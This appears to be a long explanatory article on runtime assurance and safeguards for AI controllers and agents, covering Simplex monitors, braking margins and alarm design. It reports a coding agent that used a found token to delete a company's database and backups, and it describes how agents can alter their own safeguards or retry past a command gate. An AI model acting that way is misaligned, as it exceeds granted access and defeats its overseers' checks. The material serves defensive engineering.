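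These models are now old, but the overlap persists in newer work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They scored each pair's shared errors on a scale from 0, no more than chance would produce, to 1, the highest possible excess over chance. They also measured the similarity of the models' ordinary writing by compressing texts from both together. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so picking dissimilar models roughly halved the excess but did not remove it.

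Models can share errors even more often on specialised tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

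These figures don't measure the PFD of a checker, because judging a proposed command is a different task from answering a multiple-choice question, and may be easier. The closest evidence is another experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which one model marked the answers of others. It gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the same developer or family as the marking model.

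The pressure-sensor formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a checker misses 1% of harmful commands in a test with varied examples, but in use, 30% of the agent's harmful commands come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, such as mistaking a live database for a test copy. The checker would then miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 31%, of harmful commands. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it is worth testing a checker on mistakes the agent has actually made. Testing it on obviously dangerous commands would reveal little about the cases in which both models are wrong.

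### An agent that can reach its own safeguard

A pump that overfills a tank can't change the setting of the high-level trip, but an AI agent may be able to change its own safeguards. If it works under an administrator's account, it can change the filter that checks its commands, switch off logging or delete the backups that people would need after a mistake. An agent told to free up disk space might delete old backups because they take up too much of it, without any wish to escape control.

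PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database and backups in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so one command removed both. The newest separate copy was three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

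A backup like that may restore perfectly in every test and still fail to protect against this kind of demand. The token was the shared dependency, so a second backup that the token could access would have been lost too.

Spacecraft designers have a similar problem with human operators, who may disable the backup by mistake when the primary equipment has already failed. NASA's *HR-34*, a page of guidance in its software engineering handbook, recommends requiring a separate command to disable each redundant control channel. Before the primary channel shuts down, the software should check that the backup is available. Disabling the backup should take two independent commands.

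Requiring two separate commands or a confirmation prompt works less well against an agent, which can issue both commands and answer the prompt itself. At least one of the commands has to require a credential that the agent cannot obtain. For backups, that means keeping a copy under a separate account, preferably in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. The owner pays for more storage and has to wait longer to delete obsolete data.

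An engineer testing the safeguard's independence should consider every credential the agent could find, as well as those it received for the job. This involves searching the files and settings the agent can access, then checking whether each login or token could be used to alter the safeguard, its settings, its records or the backups.

### The case for a simple guard

If AI systems are hard to verify and tend to share each other's mistakes, one answer is to keep AI out of the safeguard altogether. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for surrounding AI components with guards that engineers build by conventional methods and understand almost completely.

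The argument for an independent safeguard starts with the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again is only about even. A critical system on an airliner must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers don't have to test for that long because the design and its verification give them strong reasons to believe that no dangerous faults remain. Testing then only has to support that belief. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody understands it well enough to make the same case.

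Bloomfield and Rushby therefore base the argument for safety on the guard. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. The guard's builders need to verify only those two systems, however complicated the AI is.

Many hazards are much harder to recognise than a line on a map. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, and machine learning is the best way to do that. If the guard relies on the AI's picture of the road, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that picture. A second AI vision system may help, but Bloomfield and Rushby call it "naive" to estimate the chance that both systems fail by multiplying their failure probabilities. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and both systems may fail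 on them.

A guard with simpler perception avoids this problem but has others. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier safety monitor for cars that detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance, so its designers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor detects only that something is there, and its only response is to bring the car to a full stop. It can therefore slow the car considerably even when the AI is working properly.

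Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection and propose layered safeguards. Nuclear power stations have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system in case both fail. In a car, a second AI system could serve as the limitation system and change lanes early, so that a simple emergency brake seldom has to act. The safety claim would still depend on the brake. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements and regard only those with a conventionally built backup as fully assured.

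This works only if the brake can deal with every important hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it probably can't. For example, emergency braking doesn't help when a robotaxi is blocking a fire engine. Sometimes it is better to change the system's task. An automated shuttle bus on its own track has far less to recognise than one in city traffic, so a simple safeguard may be enough, but the operator has to pay for the track and can't send the bus anywhere else.

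The same limit applies to AI agents. A few lines of conventional code can block every command that would delete a backup, whatever the agent misunderstands, but no such rule can determine whether a report is misleading. Programs that an agent writes fall in between, because a conventional tool can test them without information about how the agent wrote them, but only for faults that someone thought to test for.

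## Designing the monitor, the handover and the safe state

A safeguard can be simple, independent and correct, and still act too late. The pressure trip on the steam-heated vessel only has to close a valve, but a safeguard that takes over a moving car must do so while there is still enough road to stop. Its designer has to choose what it measures, when it takes control, what safe state it should bring the car to and when it gives control back.

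### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used in the 1990s to try out new control software on running equipment. Lui Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

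*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a company with two sorting programs, a fast one that can't be verified and a slow one that has been. The company can run the fast program, prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items, and then check the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

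A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the system would still be controllable after carrying out the command. The procedure has five steps:

1. The untrusted controller, such as an AI driving system, proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the state of the system (for a car, its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead) and predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next check.
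3. If the trusted backup could still bring the system to safety from that predicted state, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes control and brings the system to a safe state.
5. Once the system is well clear of the danger, control returns to the untrusted controller, either automatically or after a person agrees.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. While the sophisticated controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older design can handle. The untrusted controller can also be a person, as with Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive if the pilot has passed out.

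According to Sha, engineers must verify that the untrusted controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup always runs in time, and that it still works under every fault they have planned for.

### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains all the states from which the backup can still reach safety without causing the harm on the way. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

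The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still inside the recoverable set, because outside it the backup can no longer save the system. The monitor also has to trigger the switch some margin before the edge of the set, since the system keeps moving between checks and while the backup takes effect.

The size of the set of recoverable states depends on the backup. A car whose backup can steer around an obstacle can recover from closer range than one whose backup can only brake. A more capable backup therefore lets the AI operate closer to the hazard, but it also gives engineers more to verify.

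### How early a car has to brake

The following figures are invented. An AI system drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that it has failed to notice. The backup can only brake. It slows the car by 6 m/s every second, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to start working. The distance it needs is

delay × speed + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 0.3 × 20 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m

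At this speed, the edge of the recoverable set is 39.3 m from the obstacle. If the backup took over at 35 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

A trigger set at exactly 39.3 m would be too late. The distance sensor may read up to 2 m too far, and the car covers another 2 m in the 0.1 seconds between the monitor's checks. The trigger should therefore be set at about 43.3 m. In the worst case, the sensor reads just over 43.3 m when the true distance is 41.3 m, so the monitor doesn't trigger until the next check, when the car is 39.3 m away, which is just enough.

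| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Trigger distance with both margins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 14.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 39.3 m | 43.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 84.0 m | 89.0 m |

A fixed trigger at 43.3 m would be too late at 30 m/s and needlessly early at 10 m/s, so the monitor has to measure speed as well as distance.

Even a trigger distance of 43.3 m is enough only if the AI doesn't speed up. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes take hold, which could be 0.4 seconds after the last check, the car would reach 21.2 m/s and the trigger would have to be at about 47.7 m. A monitor that doesn't check the AI's proposed command must be designed for the worst command the AI could give.

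Returning control to the AI needs a separate threshold. Suppose the readings are accurate and the backup takes over at 43.3 m. After 2.5 seconds of braking, the car is doing 5 m/s and is 6.1 m from the obstacle. The trigger distance at that speed is also 6.1 m, so from then on a monitor with a single threshold would return control to an AI that still hasn't detected the obstacle. The AI might accelerate, the backup would brake again, and the car would lurch towards the obstacle. It is better to keep the backup in control until the car has stopped and a person or an independent check has confirmed that the way is clear.

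### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe two working examples they built in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the first, a small neural network balances a rod upright on the end of a motor-driven arm, with a standard controller as the backup. They estimated the backup's recoverable set mathematically and scored every state from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of that set. The backup takes over when the score reaches 1 and hands back control only when the score falls below 0.1, so the two controllers don't keep alternating.

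When someone pushed the rod hard, the network's commands made the rod less stable. The backup took over, restored the balance and returned control to the network. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. This is a sensible precaution, because the slowest command took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

This monitor uses the current state without predicting the next one, which in the car example would be like leaving out the 2 m for the monitoring interval. Nesti and colleagues accepted this shortcut because computing time was tight, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments, but they still advise designers to account for it. When they varied their simulation's parameters by 5%, they found no states wrongly classed as recoverable, though they note that such sampling cannot prove that none exist.

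The second example is a small rover that drives along a corridor. Its recoverable set was harder to express in equations, so Nesti and colleagues defined three zones around it and chose their limits by experiment. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the rover to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s and when they threw a cardboard box in front of it. In a simulated attack that doubled the AI's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover and it finished the course.

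These demonstrations of the mechanism are convincing, but they don't establish a failure rate. The rover also has two weaknesses of the kind described in the last section. The AI and the monitor use the same lidar, so a false distance reading could mislead both. Nesti and colleagues also kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. They considered this safe because the neural network cannot command more than 1 m/s, but the protection then depends partly on a limit in the AI, which the simulated attack removed. The rover hit nothing on that run, but a single run is weak evidence.

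### Correcting an action instead of taking over

A safeguard can also leave the AI in control and change only its unsafe actions. If the number of situations and actions is limited, engineers can work out beforehand which actions are acceptable in each situation. A *shield* then removes the others from the AI's choices. For example, it could prevent a warehouse robot from entering an aisle while a forklift is there. The rules also have to keep the robot out of positions where every action is unsafe.

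For continuous movement, engineers can use a *control barrier function*, a formula for how much safety margin is left. The safeguard allows the margin to shrink only gradually and changes the AI's command as little as it can to achieve that. In a simplified version of the car example, with no delay or sensor error, the margin h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × 6)

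Suppose the designer allows h to shrink at a rate of no more than half its current value per second. A little calculus then gives the highest acceleration that the AI may use:

maximum acceleration = 6 × (0.5 × h ÷ speed − 1)

| Distance to the obstacle at 20 m/s | What the safeguard allows |
|---|---|
| 100 m | Acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | Constant speed, but no acceleration |
| 60 m | Only braking at 2 m/s² or more |
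| 40 m | Only braking at 5 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | Only full braking at 6 m/s² |

A Simplex backup would do nothing until the last moment and then brake hard. The barrier function intervenes much earlier and more gently, which is more comfortable for passengers and less surprising to the driver behind. Its disadvantage is that the AI remains in control. If the AI has lost track of the road, correcting each command may prevent collisions without getting the car to a safe place.

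Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest combining the two methods by correcting isolated unsafe actions and switching to the backup for more serious failures. This seems the right division wherever engineers have the resources to build and verify both.

### The cost of simply stopping

The simplest backup only stops the system. It needs little software, and it may be enough where standing still is safe, as it is for the rover. But a monitor that can only stop the system will also stop it for hazards that call for a milder response.

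Bansal and colleagues measured this effect in a driving simulator. They placed an obstacle in the lane next to the car's and made the driving AI ignore it. With the stop-only lidar monitor from the last section, the car finished only one run in ten. Their new design, Synergistic Simplex, also uses the AI's lane detector, so it can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane and just ease off the throttle for those in the next lane. With it, the car finished seven runs in ten. The car had no collisions with either design. Without a monitor, the AI finished all ten runs, but in tests with the obstacle in the car's own lane, it hit the obstacle every time.

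Synergistic Simplex can also tell the AI where the obstacle is so it can choose another path before the brakes come on. In a different simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The brake still has to remain available because the AI did not always change lanes early enough.

The improved design depends on accurate lane detection. If the lane detector misplaces the lane, the safeguard may only ease off the throttle for an obstacle straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, their design can protect less well than the earlier one, though never worse than the AI alone. In their main experiment, one driving model performed both functions using the same sensors, so a joint failure is quite plausible. The experiment could not measure how often this would happen, because they assumed that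 the lane detector was always right. They also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car can be a hazard. Suppose a van follows the car at 20 m/s, 30 m behind, and its driver takes two seconds to react. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the van brakes equally hard, the van will hit it at about 11 m/s. If the car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the van's driver can avoid a collision by braking slightly harder than the car. Emergency braking is right when there is an obstacle ahead, but if the AI fails when the road ahead is clear, braking hard may create the only danger.

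SAE International, which publishes standard terms for automated driving, calls the goal a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first, depending on the situation. "Minimal risk" is a better description than "safe", because a car stopped in a tunnel or just over the top of a hill may still be in considerable danger.

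The backup usually has to do more to reach a better stopping place. Stopping in the lane takes little more than working brakes, while reaching the hard shoulder takes steering and a view of the traffic alongside. To drive to the next exit, the backup has to do most of what the AI was doing before it failed. If the AI failed because its cameras stopped working, a backup that needs the same cameras can't get the car to the shoulder. The designer therefore has to prepare several stopping manoeuvres and make the system choose among them according to what still works.

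Choosing the wrong safe state can cause serious harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres. Staying where it was would have been much safer, but the software had to detect that she was there to choose that option.

A backup may also be too weak to reach any good outcome. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a vehicle that received faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a closed area. Ordinary safety monitors let these commands through because the commands pose no immediate risk of a crash. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would endanger either the vehicle or the mission.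 The fallback then keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

The vehicle completed its mission in 73% of 108 runs, compared with 44% under a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. Having the monitor look four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and cut fallback activations from about 17 per run to about five. On runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of workable commands. The next section covers how people respond to such errors.

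The 30 failures are the most useful result. The fallback activated in all of them but was not enough, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the vehicle needs a stronger fallback. Their method also omits an essential part of Simplex. The monitor predicts where the AI's command would lead, but not whether the fallback could still recover. Without that check, a monitor can detect the problem correctly but hand over a vehicle that is already outside the recoverable set.

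### What the guarantee depends on

A runtime assurance system can come with a mathematical proof that it will never allow a crash. The proof applies to a model of the car and the road, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid if the real system differs significantly from that model. In the braking example, the guarantee holds only if the monitor detects the obstacle and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s².

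Suppose the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s now takes 56 m, so with the same margins the monitor should trigger at 60 m. If it still triggers at 43.3 m, it will switch as designed, but the car will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s or more. More thorough software testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the software meets its specification.

The obvious remedy is to measure the grip of the road, but sometimes no available sensor can do that in time. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that no clever rule can make up for the missing information. Consider an action that is safe on a dry road and unsafe on a slippery one, such as holding 20 m/s with an obstacle 50 m ahead. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows the action on the slippery road, β the chance that it refuses the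 action on the dry one, and δ a measure of how well the sensors can distinguish the two roads, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensors cannot distinguish a slippery road from a dry one at all, a monitor that allows the action on a slippery road at most 1% of the time must refuse it on a dry road at least 99% of the time. When δ is 0.3, the monitor must still refuse the action on a dry road at least 69% of the time.

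The designer can avoid this dilemma by choosing actions that are safe on both roads, which here means always using the 60 m trigger or driving more slowly. The designer can also keep the car off the road when it might be slippery. Both options reduce performance, so a better sensor is worth buying if it costs less than the lost performance is worth.

Zheng and colleagues add that a monitor cannot check some safety properties during operation, because they depend on hidden physical conditions or future events, or take too long to calculate. Designers can set a threshold from test results instead, but those results don't prove the threshold is always safe. If a car with a 43.3 m trigger stops in time in 500 tests, the owner has learned something about the roads, tyres and loads tested, but less about others.

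### Replacing the controller

Wan and colleagues also work out when engineers can update the AI without repeating the safety argument. Their paper is a draft with proofs but no experiments. They consider any controller that proposes actions to a gate, which either allows an action or hands control to a verified fallback.

A common way of building such a gate turns out to be unsafe. Suppose the gate tests each proposed action and wrongly admits 5% of the dangerous ones. If the AI may try again after a refusal, and the errors of the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous proposals gets through is

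1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, an AI that submits 50 unsafe proposals has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without the AI trying to defeat the gate, because many planners routinely try alternatives until one is accepted. Retrying gives no advantage if all the tests make the same error, but a designer would need evidence to assume that. A new AI that generates more alternatives could therefore make the system more dangerous even if the gate is unchanged.

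Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate first determine the complete set of acceptable actions from its own information, then admit only proposals within that set. The gate may still get the set wrong, but receiving ten proposals instead of one doesn't make that more likely. The controller must also have no other route to the brakes or valves, and the gate must not relax its rules because the controller reports high confidence.

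If the gate meets these conditions and the fallback is sound, the same upper limit on the probability of a safety violation applies to every controller, including one that uses the gate's design to search for its errors. A worse controller only makes the fallback act more often. Simplex, shields and control barrier functions all fit this scheme, as long as the monitor has access to the full state and its model is correct.

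The owner should still repeat the risk calculation after an update. Wan and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how often the fallback fails, but real brakes or valves have more chances to fail if the updated controller calls on them more often. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary system.

### Why language-model agents get weaker guarantees

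The braking guarantee is possible because a few measurements describe the hazard and a short equation predicts what will happen next. No comparable equation exists for an agent that answers customers' emails or manages files, and neither does a reliable measure of how close the agent is to causing harm. Without such a measure, an engineer cannot define the boundary of the recoverable set, let alone prove that the switch happens inside it.

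Building a backup is also hard. A simple controller can brake a car, but no simple program can take over a half-finished negotiation with a supplier. Usually the only fallback is to refuse the action or pass it to a person. Agents commonly respond to a refusal by trying another command, so a gate that judges each command separately is exposed to the retry problem.

Zheng and colleagues propose making more of the problem measurable by having a language or vision model describe the situation in explicit terms, such as objects and distances. A conventional monitor then checks that description against formal rules. This makes the rules easier to verify, but the monitor will still miss any hazard that the description omits.

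Industrial plants are a middle case, because a language model's advice may be hard to verify but the plant itself follows known equations. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing such advice before anyone relies on it. The method checks whether the evidence supports the proposed action, whether the model has the authority to propose it, and what a simulation predicts would happen. An action that fails any essential check is rejected however well it does on the others, and advice to wait or call a person can be the right answer. The paper states that the method does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. A pass shows only that the proposal satisfied the particular description of the plant used in the test.

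Designers can sometimes give an agent a recoverable set by making its actions reversible. If the system copies a database before every change, and the agent cannot reach the copies, an engineer can test whether restoring them works and how long it takes. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a person some time to cancel them. These measures protect only against harm that someone can undo. Restoring a copy of the database will reverse a deletion, but it won't help once the agent has sent a confidential file outside the company.

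## Setting the trigger so that people still respond

When the braking monitor in the last section triggers unnecessarily, the car stops and loses some time. If a monitor can only alert a person, unnecessary alarms also do harm beyond the lost time, because people who have answered many false alarms tend to answer the next one more slowly, or not at all. A designer who lowers the threshold to catch more hazards may therefore end up with less protection.

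### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Suppose a monitor checks an AI controller once a minute, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real hazard. The designer can choose between two detectors. The sensitive one raises an alarm for 99% of hazards and 1% of harmless checks. The strict one raises an alarm for 90% of hazards and 0.01% of harmless checks.

A million checks take a little under two years and include 100 hazards. The sensitive detector catches 99 of them, but it also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 harmless checks, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true:

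PPV = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.01

The detector classifies 99% of checks correctly, but only about one in 100 of its alarms is true. The strict detector catches 90 hazards and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 47% of its alarms are true.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that, in practice, even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV).

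Improving the AI system makes the problem worse. If a new version of the controller causes a hazard in only one check in 100,000, the PPV of the same strict detector falls from 47% to about 8%. The plant is safer, but the operators now see about 11 false alarms for every true one.

### Multiplying detection by response

An alarm prevents harm only if the detector picks up the hazard and a person then acts. Suppose, for illustration, that operators respond to 30% of the sensitive detector's alarms and 95% of the strict detector's.

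| In a million checks with 100 hazards | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Alarms that are true (PPV) | 1% | 47% |
| Alarms that operators answer (assumed) | 30% | 95% |
| Hazards that operators deal with | About 30 | About 86 |

The less sensitive detector protects far better, but it still leaves about 14% of hazards unanswered, which is more than the one failure in ten that analysts usually assume for an operator's response to an alarm. The more sensitive detector leaves about 70% unanswered, although an analyst who looked only at its 99% detection rate would think it easily met the one-in-ten assumption.

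The ranking reverses if operators answer more than about 86% of the sensitive detector's alarms. They might do so if the hazard were common. If one check in ten involved a hazard, about 92% of these alarms would be true, and operators would have little reason to ignore them. Operators might also answer most of the true alarms if they could quickly check another instrument to see which ones were real.

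The sensitive detector also protects better if the safeguard acts without a person, because it then deals with 99 hazards instead of 90. But it would act unnecessarily about 14 times a day, compared with once a week for the strict detector. That may be tolerable if the safeguard delays a command for a few seconds, but not if it shuts down a distillation column.

### The cry-wolf experiments

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which people expected an electric shock. In one version, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning began. If people behave similarly at work, an operator who dismisses the first alarm may not reconsider when the second sounds.

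Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how far response falls when alarms are unreliable. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none.

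Matching is a poor strategy when a missed hazard is serious and the alarms look alike, because the operator ignores true alarms as often as false ones. If operators matched perfectly in the earlier example, they would deal with about one of the 100 hazards with the sensitive detector and about 43 with the strict one. The assumed response rates of 30% and 95% are therefore higher than matching would produce. But students in a laboratory have much less to lose than a control-room operator, so their exact percentages may not apply to operators.

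In a later experiment, people could check each alarm for themselves. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials that counted.

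One group had no help, and a second had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so the two imperfect alarms were wrong equally often. Dixon and his co-authors told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Average time when the alarm correctly sounded |
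|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | No alarm |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students with many false alarms took more than twice as long to report failures as students with no alarm, and they were less accurate. They confirmed 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring them, but the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms.

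A delayed response can be as harmful as disbelief. The difference between 0.41 and 1.69 seconds is about 1.3 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car from the last section would travel another 26 m in that time, which is more than half of its trigger distance.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can influence people both when it sounds and when it is quiet. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and *reliance* as the tendency to refrain from action as long as there is no alert. An operator complies by running to the valve when the alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by turning to other work because it is quiet.

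In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance (responding when the alarm sounds), and misses reduce only reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). If an alarm often sounds for no reason but never misses a hazard, the operator would doubt it when it sounds and relax completely when it doesn't.

The students' behaviour only half fitted this theory. Those whose alarm missed many failures responded to it as quickly as those with a perfect alarm, so misses did not reduce their compliance. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. But frequent false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Students who had many false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect alarm even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure.

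Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may make people think the whole device is faulty. They also concede that the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with misses only eight, so the interruptions alone may have disrupted the steering. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone. Those with frequent false alarms looked more at the system gauges and less at their other tasks, which supports the idea that attention shifts.

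Over-reliance is a form of the misuse described earlier. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a recognised cause of bad outcomes in computer-supported decisions. A strict threshold makes over-reliance more likely, because people have fewer reasons to look, and more dangerous, because the alarm misses more hazards.

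### Is there a minimum reliability?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed earlier experiments to find out how accurate an aid has to be before it helps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that the pair found a threshold of 70% to 75% accuracy, below which people may do worse with the aid than without it.

Designers should not use this figure as a specification. Reliability here means the share of all checks that the detector gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. When hazards are rare, almost any detector scores well on this measure. The sensitive detector is right on 99% of checks, yet 99 of its 100 alarms are false. A detector that never sounded would be right 99.99% of the time, because it would be wrong only when there was a hazard. The threshold comes largely from experiments in which hazards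 were common, so it is a poor guide to designing alarms for rare ones.

An aid whose reliability is above the threshold doesn't always help either. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. Compared with having no aid, the students were slower with the 50% aid, as expected for an aid below the threshold, and not significantly faster with the 82% aid.

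It matters more whether the alarm is better than the person using it. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. One alarm had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.9 and the other 0.7. They scored how well each person or alarm could tell faulty products from good ones, where 0 meant pure guessing and higher scores were better.

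| | Alarm with a PPV of 0.9 | Alarm with a PPV of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Students alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Students with the alarm, no feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Students with the alarm, told after each decision if they were right | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The students would have done best by always following the better alarm and always ignoring the worse one. Instead they gave some weight to both. The better alarm did not significantly improve their score without feedback, and the worse one lowered it with or without feedback. An alarm that is right 70% of the time can therefore do harm if the operator is right more often.

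Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to follow an alarm when they trusted it more than themselves, but their data did not support this. They suspect that people treat the alarm as a teammate and feel that both should contribute. If so, "use your judgement" is a bad instruction to give operators when the alarm is clearly better or clearly worse than they are.

### When people tolerate false alarms

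The best evidence that false alarms don't always make people ignore warnings comes from cars. Studies of police crash records have found that forward collision warnings reduce crashes, although only a small proportion of the warnings in everyday driving precede a near-collision. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reviews this work alongside several simulator studies. In some of these, drivers braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false. In others, drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a real danger.

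In their own experiments, Song and Wolfe showed drivers short clips from real dashboard cameras. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to indicate which side it was on. A beep accompanied 80% of the hazards. When the beep came half a second early, drivers located the hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner than without a beep. A slightly late beep also helped, and the missing beeps did no apparent harm.

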